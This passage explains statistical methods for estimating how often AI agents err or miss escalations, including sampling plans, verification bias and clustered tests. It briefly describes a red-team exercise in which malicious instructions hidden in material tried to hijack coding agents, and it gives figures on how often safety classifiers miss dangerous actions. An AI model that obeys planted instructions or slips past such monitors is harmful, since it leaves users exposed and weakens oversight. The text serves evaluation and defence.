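Stopping at a fixed number of errors is itself a well-studied method, called inverse binomial sampling. Mendo and Hernando (2008), in *Estimation of a probability with optimum guaranteed confidence in inverse binomial sampling*, trace it to a 1945 paper by J. B. S. Haldane. The method needs a small correction to the estimate. Because the last decision checked is always an error, the plain ratio *k*/*N* of errors to decisions is too high on average. The unbiased estimate is

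$$\hat p = \frac{k-1}{N-1}$$

where *N* is the number of decisions checked. If the 30th error comes at decision 3,000, this gives 0.967% instead of 1%.

The team can't predict how many decisions it will have to observe, but it can state the relative precision of its estimate before it knows anything about the error rate. To guarantee with 90% confidence that the estimate and the true rate differ by a factor of at most 1.5, a simple estimator needs 18 errors and Mendo and Hernando's improved one needs 17. They prove that no estimator based on this kind of sampling can do it with fewer. Mansfield and Wayman give only 11 errors for a margin of 50%, mostly because their band is looser, reaching down to half the observed rate instead of two thirds.

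Huber (2013), in *An unbiased estimate for the probability of heads on a coin*, gives an estimate whose relative error has exactly the same distribution for every true error rate. The method assigns each checked decision a random waiting time, drawn from an exponential distribution with an average of 1. The team stops at the *k*th error, adds up all the waiting times, and divides *k* − 1 by the total. The relative error doesn't depend on the true rate because the total follows a Gamma distribution, and changing the rate only rescales it.

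With *k* = 30, Huber's distribution gives about a 90% chance that the estimate is within 30% of the true rate. Testing until 30 errors appear therefore meets the Rule of 30's accuracy, provided that the team can run an open-ended test. For a margin of 10% at 95% confidence, Huber gives 388 errors, almost the same as Iyer's 386. Not knowing the rate in advance adds few decisions on average. At a true rate of 1%, the method uses about 2.5% more than the smallest fixed sample that a tester who already knew the rate could choose.

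Simpler guarantees require observing more errors. *Probability Estimation with Truncated Inverse Binomial Sampling* (2019) gives a formula for the number of errors at which to stop. Its guarantee holds for every true rate, and the estimate is the plain ratio of errors to decisions. At 90% confidence, the formula gives 95 errors for a margin of 30%, about three times the figure for rough precision, and 681 for a margin of 10%, about two and a half times the figure for fine precision.

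Inverse sampling does not limit the sample size, so in practice almost every tester also sets a maximum, as *A Theory of Truncated Inverse Sampling* (2008) observes. A team might stop at 30 errors or 30,000 decisions, whichever comes first. If it reaches 30,000 decisions first, the rate is probably below 0.1% and the relative margin is wider than planned. The 2019 paper deals with this by accepting an estimate that is within either a chosen share of the true rate or a chosen number of percentage points of it. For a very low rate, a margin of 0.05 percentage points may be all the team needs.

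Stopping at a fixed error count also differs from watching the results and stopping when they look good enough. In *Stopping rules for Monte Carlo methods*, a review of methods for deciding during sampling when to stop, Wu and Kawai (2025) point out that rules based on relative precision can stop too early if the running average is unusually high compared with its variance. For example, an early run of errors makes the rate look high and the relative margin look small, so a team that stops then will report too high a rate with too much confidence. Stopping after a lucky stretch without errors makes the reported rate too low, which is usually more dangerous.

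### When no errors appear

A sample without errors can't give a relative margin, because the observed rate is zero. It can still give an upper limit. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent decisions are all correct is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

Any higher rate would produce a clean sample less than one time in twenty. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

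$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the Rule of 3.

| Clean decisions | Exact 95% upper limit | Rule of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Iyer considers the approximation satisfactory for samples of about 30 decisions or more. For other confidence levels, 2.3 (90%), 4.6 (99%) or 6.9 (99.9%) replaces the 3. The one-sided 95% limits are lower than the upper limits of a two-sided 95% interval because the whole 5% chance of missing the true rate is on one side. The two-sided interval would use 3.7 for a sample with no errors.

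Showing that an error rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 decisions without an error, while roughly estimating a rate of 0.1% takes 30,000 decisions. Setting an upper limit takes fewer decisions because it is a weaker result. After 3,000 decisions without an error, the true rate could be 0.09% or one in a million. Even one error in the 3,000 raises the limit to about 0.16%, and more decisions are then needed. An agent with a true rate of 0.05%, half the permitted level, has only a 22% chance of making no errors in 3,000 decisions, so requiring none is a demanding condition for approval.

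### Very rare and serious errors

Some errors, such as deleting a company's only copy of its records, are so harmful that even one in 10,000 decisions is too many. The formulas still apply, but the number of decisions to observe soon becomes impractical. This problem arose in aviation and car safety long before it arose with software agents.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered software that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. At that limit, the software fails about once in 10 billion hours, so a single copy would have to run for 1.14 million years, on average, to produce one failure. Running 10,000 copies in parallel would shorten the wait to 114 years, but a rough estimate of the failure rate takes 30 failures.

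Butler and Finelli also examined the popular shortcut of fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the falling failure rate. They fitted a trend to published data on six programs. For one program, the trend reached the required reliability only after 23 bugs were removed, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that act rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system receives ten inputs a second and each takes a tenth of a second to test, the expected time to the first failure is 1.14 million years. With the same test time, it falls to 1.3 years for a system that receives one input a day and 16 days for one that receives one a month. An agent that approves a few large payments a day is more like these slow systems than like a flight controller. But Butler and Finelli caution that someone must also check whether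 each output was correct, which often takes longer than producing it. If an agent's decisions need human review, this may remove most of the advantage. Simulated cases must also resemble real ones.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars. In 2013, human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths and had 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The table shows how many test miles it would take to compare a self-driving car with each of these rates.

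| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the benchmark, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The rate to within 20%, if it equals the benchmark | 8.8 billion miles | 51 million miles |
| The rate is lower than the benchmark, if it is truly 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion miles | 65 million miles |

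The first row uses the Rule of 3, dividing 3 by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to get 275 million miles. The second uses the simple formula for relative precision, which requires (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 deaths, and dividing that by the same rate gives 8.8 billion miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the first distance and about 400 years to cover the second. For crashes, the same fleet would need one month and 2.3 years, respectively. Testing can therefore measure the common, milder failures directly, but fatal ones are too rare to measure this way. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot prove safety by test driving alone and also need other methods.

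In December 2025, on a system safety mailing list, the software researcher Derek Jones criticized the choice of 100 cars. He called the 400-year figure silly and calculated that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025) replied on the same list, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass operation in the first place. A large fleet on public roads can show afterwards whether the cars were safe enough, but the public bears the risk while the evidence accumulates.

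The same choice arises with agents. An agent that makes ten million decisions a month for its users will make about 30 one-in-a-million errors in three months. If someone detects them all, the company will have a rough estimate of the rate, but about 30 users will have suffered an error.

### What prior evidence can save

Engineers judge a system by its test record, and also by how they built it, what they verified, and how similar systems performed. Strigini and the computer scientist Bev Littlewood argued in 1993 for a Bayesian approach, in which test results update the confidence engineers already had.

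Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, worked this out for the RAND example. A full Bayesian analysis requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which few engineers could justify. Their method needs only the assessor's confidence *θ* that the true rate is at or below some ambitious goal *ε*, and a floor below which the rate can't plausibly lie. It then uses the distribution that fits these statements and gives the least confidence in the final claim.

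Suppose the claim is that the rate is no higher than *p*, and the test has produced *n* clean trials. The least favourable case puts probability *θ* on a rate of exactly *ε* and the remaining 1 − *θ* on a rate just above *p*, where a bad system is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. Bayes' rule then gives the confidence in the claim:

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

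Setting this to 95% and solving for *n*, with both rates small, gives

$$n \approx \frac{\ln\!\left(19\,\dfrac{1-\theta}{\theta}\right)}{p-\varepsilon}$$

The 19 is the ratio of 95% to 5%. With 90% prior confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles without a death, rather than RAND's 275 million, are enough to claim that they are at least as safe as humans. With 10% prior confidence, the same claim requires 476 million miles.

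The same formula works for an agent. Suppose a team built an agent with a goal of one serious error per million decisions, and wants 95% confidence that the actual rate is at most one in 10,000.

| Prior confidence that the agent meets its goal | Clean decisions needed |
|---|---|
| Not used (Rule of 3) | 30,000 |
| 10% | 51,900 |
| 50% | 29,700 |
| 90% | 7,500 |
| 95% | 0 |

The last row shows how much the Bayesian result depends on the prior. A team that is already 95% sure the agent meets its goal needs no test, because the goal is stricter than the claim. If the team is less than about 49% sure, the Bayesian method takes more decisions than the Rule of 3. The 95% also means something different in each method, since only the Bayesian figure is a probability that this agent's error rate is low enough.

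The prior evidence must therefore justify a stated level of confidence, such as 90%, in an error rate a hundred times lower than the one the test is meant to establish. Zhao and colleagues suggest two possible sources for this evidence. Engineers can verify a simple safety subsystem that does not rely on machine learning, such as one that brings a car to a safe stop. They can also ask what share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, proved free of dangerous faults after long use. For an agent, a spending limit enforced by ordinary code could provide evidence of the first kind, but only about errors that the limit prevents. A language model's good record on a benchmark seems much weaker support for a claim about one error in a million.

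A single failure can cancel the reduction in testing that prior confidence allows. Zhao and colleagues consider a car with one death on its record and a claim of at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles. With 90% prior confidence in the goal, their method takes 3.9 billion miles to support the claim, compared with 1.15 billion if all rates were equally plausible at the start. A death would be very unlikely if the car were as safe as the prior allowed, so it is strong evidence that the car is less safe. Even without failures, no amount of testing can support a claim stricter than the goal *ε*, because the assessor's statements give no reason to expect a lower rate.

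Strigini argued in 2025 that strong claims remain hard to prove even with these refinements, and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence before it. The two approaches are close on this point despite their different numbers, because Kalra and Paddock also wanted evidence from outside the road test. The Bayesian method shows how strong that evidence must be to replace a given number of miles.

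The record of checked decisions also needs to show which kind of error occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) extends the method to a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing something dangerous, much as an agent can escalate needlessly or fail to escalate. Salako and Muhammad find that if the log records failures but not their kind, an assessor who tries to use it cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Reviewers who mark an agent's decision as wrong should therefore also record whether it should have gone to a person.

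## Which decisions must be checked to find missed escalations?

The formulas so far take the number of observed errors as given, but someone has to find those errors first. Needless escalations are easy to find because a person already has to settle each escalated case and can note with little extra effort whether the agent could have handled it. Missed escalations are harder to find because they are mixed in with thousands of actions that nobody reviewed.

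In the running example, a team that reviews all 480 escalations in a month finds the 300 needless ones and none of the 20 missed ones. The team counts 180 cases that belonged with a person, all of them escalated, so the missed escalation rate appears to be 0% instead of 10%. Reviewing another year of escalations would not change this. The team can still estimate the needless escalation rate almost exactly, because it is 3.05% if all 9,520 unreviewed actions were right and 3.12% if 200 of them were wrong.

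Escalated cases provide evidence about the agent's ability only if the agent records what it would have done. If a person settles a refund at $40, a reviewer can't tell whether the agent would have got it right unless the log also contains the amount the agent proposed.

Counting how often the agent acts or escalates doesn't help either. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a safety filter for agents, recommends tracking how often the filter allows and blocks actions, but warns that these figures are not error rates. Estimating error rates requires examples with known answers or samples that someone has judged independently. An automatic checker's report of no errors can't replace them. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI judges that monitor transaction agents, argues that without independent human data, a judge's report of 0% errors doesn't limit how high the true rate could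 be.

### Verification bias and selective labels

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Doctors usually order a biopsy after an abnormal scan, so a study that counts only patients with biopsies contains few of the cancers that the scan missed. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example with 500 patients.

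| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among patients with a biopsy, the scan missed 5 of 55 cancers, or 9%. But the 40 biopsies after normal scans represent 400 patients, so the 5 cancers they found represent about 50. The 50 cancers found after abnormal scans represent about 67, because a quarter of the patients with abnormal scans had no biopsy. The corrected miss rate is 50 out of 117, or 43%.

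The statisticians Begg and Greenes proposed this correction. If a person sees every escalation, it takes a simple form for an agent:

$$\hat m = \frac{N x/n}{N x/n + C}$$

*N* is the number of actions the agent took alone, *n* is the number of those actions that reviewers checked at random, *x* is the number of misses they found, and *C* is the number of correct escalations. In the running example, *N* is 9,520 and *C* is 180. The table shows what a team would conclude from 500 random checks when the true rate is 10%.

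| Misses found in 500 checks | Chance of this result | Estimated missed escalation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 0% |
| 1 | 38% | 9.6% |
| 2 | 20% | 17.5% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 24.1% or more |

The correction removes the bias, but the estimate still depends on one or two observations. Cronin and Vickers simulated a screening study of 5,000 people, a tenth of whom had the definitive test. The study's measure of overall accuracy was about as uncertain as that of a study of 100 people who all had the test.

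Cronin and Vickers found the same weakness in published work. A study of a test for cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it had found no missed cases, but one missed case would have lowered this to about 70%. A study of a heart scan had found 32 missed cases, and changing that number to 25 or 40 moved its sensitivity of 65% by only three points. The second result agrees with the Rule of 30.

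The correction also assumes that the test result alone determined who had the definitive test. If so, predictive values are unbiased even without a correction, according to the medical review *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*. For an agent, a random sample of unreviewed actions therefore gives an unbiased estimate of their error rate without correction, but estimating the missed escalation rate requires the formula above. Checks prompted by complaints can bias both estimates.

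Machine learning researchers call a closely related problem "selective labels", a name from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017), which uses bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases that person, so the records don't show how jailed defendants would have behaved. Judges may also have noticed something in the courtroom that isn't in the files, so released and jailed defendants with identical files may still differ.

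One of Anthropic's comparisons of its classifier with manual approval has a similar limit, because it covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged for review. In the real sessions it graded from May and June 2026, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those that used the classifier. If the pipeline detects harm more easily in one type of session than in the other, the comparison is biased by an unknown amount.

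### Random checks and the elusion test

The simplest way to find missed escalations is to check the agent's actions at random. Misses make up 0.2% of its decisions, so by the Rule of 30, a rough estimate takes about 30 / 0.002 = 15,000 fully checked decisions. A person has already seen the escalations among these, which leaves about 14,300 actions to check. At five minutes per check, that is nearly 1,200 hours of work.

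Lawyers already face this problem in large lawsuits, where they use software to pick out relevant documents and may have to show that it missed few. Recall, the share of relevant documents found, corresponds to a medical test's sensitivity. Estimating recall takes about as many relevant documents as estimating sensitivity equally precisely takes patients with the disease. e-Discovery Team's *An Elusive Dialogue on Legal Search* (2012) puts the number at about 400. If 1% of the documents are relevant, reviewers have to read about 40,000 randomly chosen ones to find that many.

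A common alternative is the elusion test, which samples only the documents that the software would discard. Relativity's *Review validation statistics*, the manual for one such program, defines elusion as the share of discarded documents that are relevant, or the "error rate of the discard pile". An agent's discard pile is the set of actions it took without human review, so its elusion is the unreviewed error rate. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from an association of specialists in electronic evidence, reports that elusion tests are supplementing or even replacing full random samples, partly because full samples are too burdensome when relevant documents are rare.

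An agent can do well on an elusion test and still have a high missed escalation rate. Suppose reviewers check 500 random unreviewed actions and find no misses. By the Rule of 3, the miss rate among unreviewed actions is below 0.6% with 95% confidence. But 0.6% of the 9,520 unreviewed actions is 57 misses. If the agent correctly escalated 180 cases, it could still be missing 57 of the 237 cases that belong with a person, or 24%.

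ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall. It recommends also sampling documents that reviewers have already marked as relevant or irrelevant. The equivalent for an agent is to check some escalations a second time, because the count of 180 correct escalations comes from human judgments.

Relativity's software counts a skipped document from the discard pile as relevant, so reviewers can't improve the result by skipping difficult documents. A team could likewise count an action as a missed escalation if the reviewer can't decide.

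### Checking suspicious actions more often

Random checking spends most of the reviewers' time on actions that were almost certainly right. If the agent gives each action a confidence score, the team can divide the unreviewed actions into groups by score (statisticians call them strata) and check a larger share of the suspicious ones. Suppose group *h* contains *N*ₕ actions, and reviewers check *n*ₕ of them at random and find *x*ₕ misses. The estimated total number of misses is

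$$\hat M = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{n_h}\,x_h$$

The weight *N*ₕ/*n*ₕ is the inverse of the probability that reviewers check a given action in that group. If they check one action in 17, each miss they find counts as 17. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026), a study of how to label grievances in text, points out that pooling groups in arbitrary proportions without such weights does not estimate a well-defined quantity.

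If a share *p*ₕ of the actions in group *h* are misses, the standard error of the total is approximately

$$\text{SE}(\hat M) = \sqrt{\sum_h N_h^2\left(\frac{1}{n_h}-\frac{1}{N_h}\right)p_h(1-p_h)}$$

The term 1/*N*ₕ is there because a group that reviewers have checked completely adds no sampling error.

Suppose 16 of the 20 misses are among the 1,000 least confident unreviewed actions and the other 4 are among the remaining 8,520. The team can check 1,000 actions.

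| How the team divides its checks | Least confident 1,000 | Other 8,520 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 105 | about 895 | 13.0 |
| In proportion to group size | 105 | 895 | 13.0 |
| Equally | 500 | 500 | 8.9 |
| Best possible split | 405 | 595 | 8.7 |
| Mostly suspicious actions | 900 | 100 | 18.4 |

Splitting the checks equally cuts the standard error on the count of misses from about 13 to about 9. A simple random sample would need about 1,900 checks to do as well. These figures apply to the number of misses in this particular month. To estimate the agent's long-run rate instead, a team would drop the 1/*N*ₕ terms, which raises the two standard errors to about 14 and 10.

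Proportional sampling barely improves the estimate in this example because it only removes the chance variation in how many checks fall into each group. When errors are this rare, nearly all the uncertainty comes from which actions reviewers happen to pick within each group.

The best possible split follows a rule known as Neyman allocation, which makes the number of checks in each group proportional to

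$$N_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$$

For rare errors, the square root is close to √*p*ₕ. The suspicious actions in the example are 34 times as likely to be misses as the others, so reviewers should check them about six times as often (√34 ≈ 5.8). The team won't know these error rates in advance, but it doesn't need exact values because the equal split is almost as good as the best one.

### Why the confident group still needs checks

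If the team used all 1,000 checks on the suspicious group, it would find 16 misses but not the 4 in the confident group, and it could not tell whether that group contained 4 misses or 40. Using 900 checks on the suspicious group is worse than not grouping at all, because each of the 100 actions checked in the confident group then represents 85 actions.

Even with the equal split, much of this uncertainty remains. In about four samples out of five, the 500 checks in the confident group find none of its 4 misses, and the estimated total is about 16. Finding one would add 17 to the estimate. If the 500 checks find no misses, the Rule of 3 gives an upper limit of about 50 misses in that group. The standard error of 9 is therefore useful for comparing plans, but a cautious report should also state this upper limit.

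Confidence scores can also be wrong for actions rated as safe. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) examined 19 systems that answer questions and cite evidence. People had already judged whether the evidence supported each answer, so the researchers could replay different sampling plans and compare the results with the true rate. In one plan, an automatic score determined how 250 labels were divided among ten groups.

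For one system, the plan cut the top group's labels from 25 to 5 because its scores were close to 1. But only 77% of the answers in that group had adequate support, and the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true rate) rose by 72% compared with proportional sampling. For another system, the same plan halved the error because the groups that lost labels really were uniform. Making the scores more extreme, as an overconfident model would, raised the error in 26 of 27 tests.

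Teams can also group decisions without a confidence score. For example, the second stage of Claude Code's classifier releases most of the actions that the first stage flags. By Anthropic's March 2026 figures, these make up about 8% of the harmless actions that the classifier let through, but about 60% of the dangerous ones. The 60% is based on roughly nine misses, but the share is similar, 68%, among the misses from the 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. Reviewers looking for misses could therefore check released actions much more often than the rest.

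A finer version of the method gives each action its own probability of being checked, higher for riskier actions. Each miss found then counts as one divided by that probability. This makes full use of the scores, but a single miss on an action scored as low-risk can distort the estimate. If the action had a one-in-500 chance of being checked, the miss counts as 500, so a minimum probability is sensible.

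### How many labels these methods have saved

*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that gives each case its own probability of being sampled. A second model that takes less compute to run predicted where the tested model was likely to do badly, and the method sampled those cases more often. On four text-classification tasks, this lowered the squared error of the estimate by a median of 32% across settings. Squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, so the method needs about a third fewer labels to reach the same error. It did poorly in one setting, which the researchers traced to wrong labels in the dataset.

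Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* that the same approach failed to beat random sampling on tasks where models write out longer answers. Instead, they had a smaller model answer each question ten times and grouped the questions by how much its answers disagreed. This saved 15% to 28% of the labels across four benchmarks, with an average of 22.9%. On one benchmark, 144 labels gave the same precision as 200 random ones.

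Their method also adds 0.75 to each group's estimated standard deviation before dividing the labels among the groups. The standard deviation of right-or-wrong answers can't exceed 0.5, so questions that look easy because the smaller model gave the same answer every time still receive a substantial share of the labels.

Sampling from groups can give a worse estimate than simple random sampling if the labels are poorly divided among the groups. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) grouped GPT-5.5's answers to a large knowledge test by the model's confidence. With 200 labels, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 2.46 percentage points when each group received labels in proportion to its size, and 4.56 points when all groups received the same number. By the standard formula, a simple random sample would give an error of about 2.8 points. Proportional sampling therefore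 needed about 23% fewer labels than simple random sampling would for the same error. Equal sampling did worse because it used many of the labels on groups that contained few answers.

Liu, Zou and colleagues also recommend proportional sampling as a starting point. On three datasets of human preferences, the mean squared error was 7% to 62% higher without score groups than with ten. Adjusting the estimate afterwards with the same scores could reduce the error by at most about another 5%. Ten groups were too many when labels were scarce. On a dataset with four task categories, using ten score groups per category divided 100 labels among 40 groups, 30 of which received only two labels each. Using five score groups per category gave a smaller error.

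Some plans use early labels to decide where to collect the rest. When such plans were tested on the question-answering systems, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 88% to 94% of the time. A team that adapts its plan this way should not rely on the ordinary formulas for its final interval.

These percentages probably don't apply to missed escalations, because errors were common in most of these tests. GPT-5.5, for example, got about a fifth of the questions wrong. In the running example, where misses make up 0.2% of decisions, proportional sampling saves about 1% of the checks and the equal split saves nearly half. The saving depends mostly on how many of the misses the score places in a small group, and a team can't know that until it has found some misses.

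The saving also depends on the decision the estimate has to support. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed completed tests to find how many tasks were needed to reach the same conclusion as the full test about which of two agents was better. By Huang's criteria, 15% of the tasks were enough on one benchmark, but 90% were needed on another.

### Curated and synthetic cases

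A team can avoid searching for missed escalations by collecting or inventing cases that should go to a person and counting how many the agent fails to escalate. Every such case adds to the sample used to estimate the missed escalation rate. Anthropic obtained the 1,053 dangerous commands in its August 2026 experiment this way, by replacing one permission prompt in each session.

The resulting rate holds only for cases of that kind. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a teaching text, explains that studies that recruit sick and healthy people separately can't show how common the disease is, and that they tend to include patients whose condition is unrealistically clear-cut (spectrum bias). For similar reasons, *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), a test of whether safety filters respect a user's permissions, says its results describe its 40 written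 scenarios, not failure rates in the wider population.

The choice of cases can greatly change the measured miss rate. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Code's automatic mode missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked (115 of 142) when requests were deliberately ambiguous. Anthropic's figure for dangerous actions from real sessions was 17%.

A team that knows how often each kind of case occurs can convert test results into a miss rate for real traffic. Suppose 200 cases should go to a person, 160 of them clear and 40 ambiguous, and the agent misses 5% of the clear ones and 30% of the ambiguous ones. It then misses 8 + 12 = 20 cases, or 10%. A test set with equal numbers of both kinds would give 17.5%.

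Ambiguous cases are underrepresented among escalated cases because the agent misses them more often. It escalates 152 clear cases and 28 ambiguous ones, so only 16% of the cases that people see are ambiguous, instead of 20%. Dividing each count by the share that the agent catches in tests corrects this, giving 152 / 0.95 = 160 clear cases and 28 / 0.7 = 40 ambiguous ones. These total 200, compared with 180 escalated, so the team can estimate the 20 misses without checking any unreviewed actions. But the estimate assumes that test cases are as difficult as real ones, and it leaves out any kind of case that nobody thought to test, which random checks of real actions can find.

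Synthetic cases are also useful for building a detector, even if they are weak evidence of how well it works in practice. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, developed AI scanners that look for faults in tests of agents. The records they first collected contained few clear faults, so they created artificial ones to help develop the scanners, but they measured the scanners' performance only on natural records.

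*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tries to estimate the rate of failures so rare that 2,000 runs of a model typically contain none. Its method makes the failure more common at four levels of amplification, measures the rate at each level, and extrapolates back to normal conditions. This takes far fewer labels than direct sampling, but the estimate depends on the failure rate following the same trend down to levels where nobody has observed a failure.

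## What if the decisions are related to one another or differ in kind?

All the sample sizes so far assume that decisions are independent, but an agent's decisions often aren't. Fifty actions in one session follow the same instructions, and ten runs of one test task share the same difficulty. The later decisions provide some of the same information as the earlier ones, so they reduce uncertainty less than decisions from new sessions or tasks would.

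### The design effect

Statisticians call a group of related decisions a cluster. The intraclass correlation, *ρ*, is the correlation between two decisions from the same cluster. It equals the share of the total variance that comes from differences between clusters:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

Here *σ*ᵦ² is the variance of the clusters' own error rates and *σ*𝓌² is the average variance within a cluster. At *ρ* = 0 the decisions are unrelated, and at *ρ* = 1 the decisions in a cluster are either all correct or all wrong. If one decision is wrong, the chance that another from the same cluster is also wrong is *p* + *ρ*(1 − *p*). For an error rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.5, that chance is 55%.

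Each decision's score, 1 if wrong and 0 if right, has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and two scores from the same cluster have covariance *ρp*(1 − *p*). A cluster of *m* decisions contains *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs, so its number of errors has variance

$$m\,p(1-p) + m(m-1)\,\rho\,p(1-p) = m\,p(1-p)\,[1+(m-1)\rho]$$

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. It multiplies the variance of the estimated error rate, so *n* decisions in clusters of *m* carry as much information as a smaller number of independent ones, the effective sample size:

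$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

| Correlation *ρ* | Worth of 10 runs of one task | Worth of 50 actions in one session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

A cluster of any size provides at most as much information as 1/*ρ* independent decisions. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten repeated AI judgments of the same item provided as much information as between one and two independent judgments.

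The number of errors needed rises by the same factor. With ten decisions per session and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so rough precision requires 57 errors instead of 30.

A team can mostly avoid the problem by checking single actions from many different sessions. But a reviewer often has to read much of a session to judge one action in it, and checking a few more then costs little. If getting into a session takes *C* minutes and each check takes *c* minutes, the most precise estimate for a given amount of time comes from checking this many actions per session:

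$$m = \sqrt{\frac{C}{c}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

With ten minutes per session and one minute per check, this gives nine or ten actions at a correlation of 0.1, and three at a correlation of 0.5.

### No successful attack in 720 attempts

In July 2026 the testing company Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, tried to hijack coding agents with malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Code with its classifier switched on.

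If the runs are independent, the Rule of 3 gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.4% on the success rate. If the ten runs of each scenario always agree, the test contains only 72 separate observations, and the limit is 4.1% (1 − 0.05^(1/72)).

Nobody can tell from the counts which limit is nearer the truth. To estimate the correlation, a tester has to see whether successes cluster in the same scenarios. Ten successes in one scenario would suggest that runs of the same scenario usually have the same result, while one success in each of ten scenarios would suggest that they don't. Here every scenario had 0 successes in 10 runs, which a very safe agent would produce whatever the correlation.

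Limits for the cases in between require a model. It is tempting to put the effective sample size into the formula for a sample without errors, but Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, advises against using it in exact intervals. The effective sample size is usually not a whole number, and it matches only the variance of the independent case, not the probability of seeing no errors. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each scenario its own success rate from a Beta distribution with average *p*. The chance that all ten runs of a scenario fail is then

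$$\prod_{i=0}^{9}\left(1-\frac{p\,(1-\rho)}{1-\rho+i\rho}\right)$$

The upper limit is the *p* at which this chance, raised to the power of 72, equals 5%.

| Assumed correlation | Upper limit, beta-binomial | Upper limit, effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| 0.9 | 3.2% | 3.7% |
| 1 | 4.1% | 4.1% |

More runs of the same scenarios would not settle the matter if they all failed too. With 100 runs each, the limit for independent runs would fall to 0.04%, but the limit for runs that always agree would stay at 4.1%. By contrast, 720 different scenarios run once each would give 0.4% whatever the correlation between runs. (All these limits treat the scenarios as a random sample of the attacks an agent will meet. The attacks in this test had been optimised against a different Claude model.)

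Kaur gives an older example of how repeated runs can obscure a result. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 test prompts had produced a harmful response from its Claude 2 model, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But the testers had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and Anthropic didn't report how many of those were harmful. The rate per response is more useful because users receive responses, but readers can't calculate it from the report.

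### Many people or many attempts

Testers of fingerprint and face recognition met the same problem decades ago. Mansfield and Wayman warn that ten attempts by each of 100 people are not equivalent to one attempt by each of 1,000. Some people have worn fingerprints or stand awkwardly in front of the camera, and the system fails on them again and again. If *n* people make *m* attempts each, and personal error rates have variance *σ*², the variance of the observed error rate is

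$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{p(1-p)-\sigma^2}{mn}$$

Extra attempts by the same people shrink only the second term. (Writing *σ*² as *ρp*(1 − *p*) turns the expression into the design-effect formula.)

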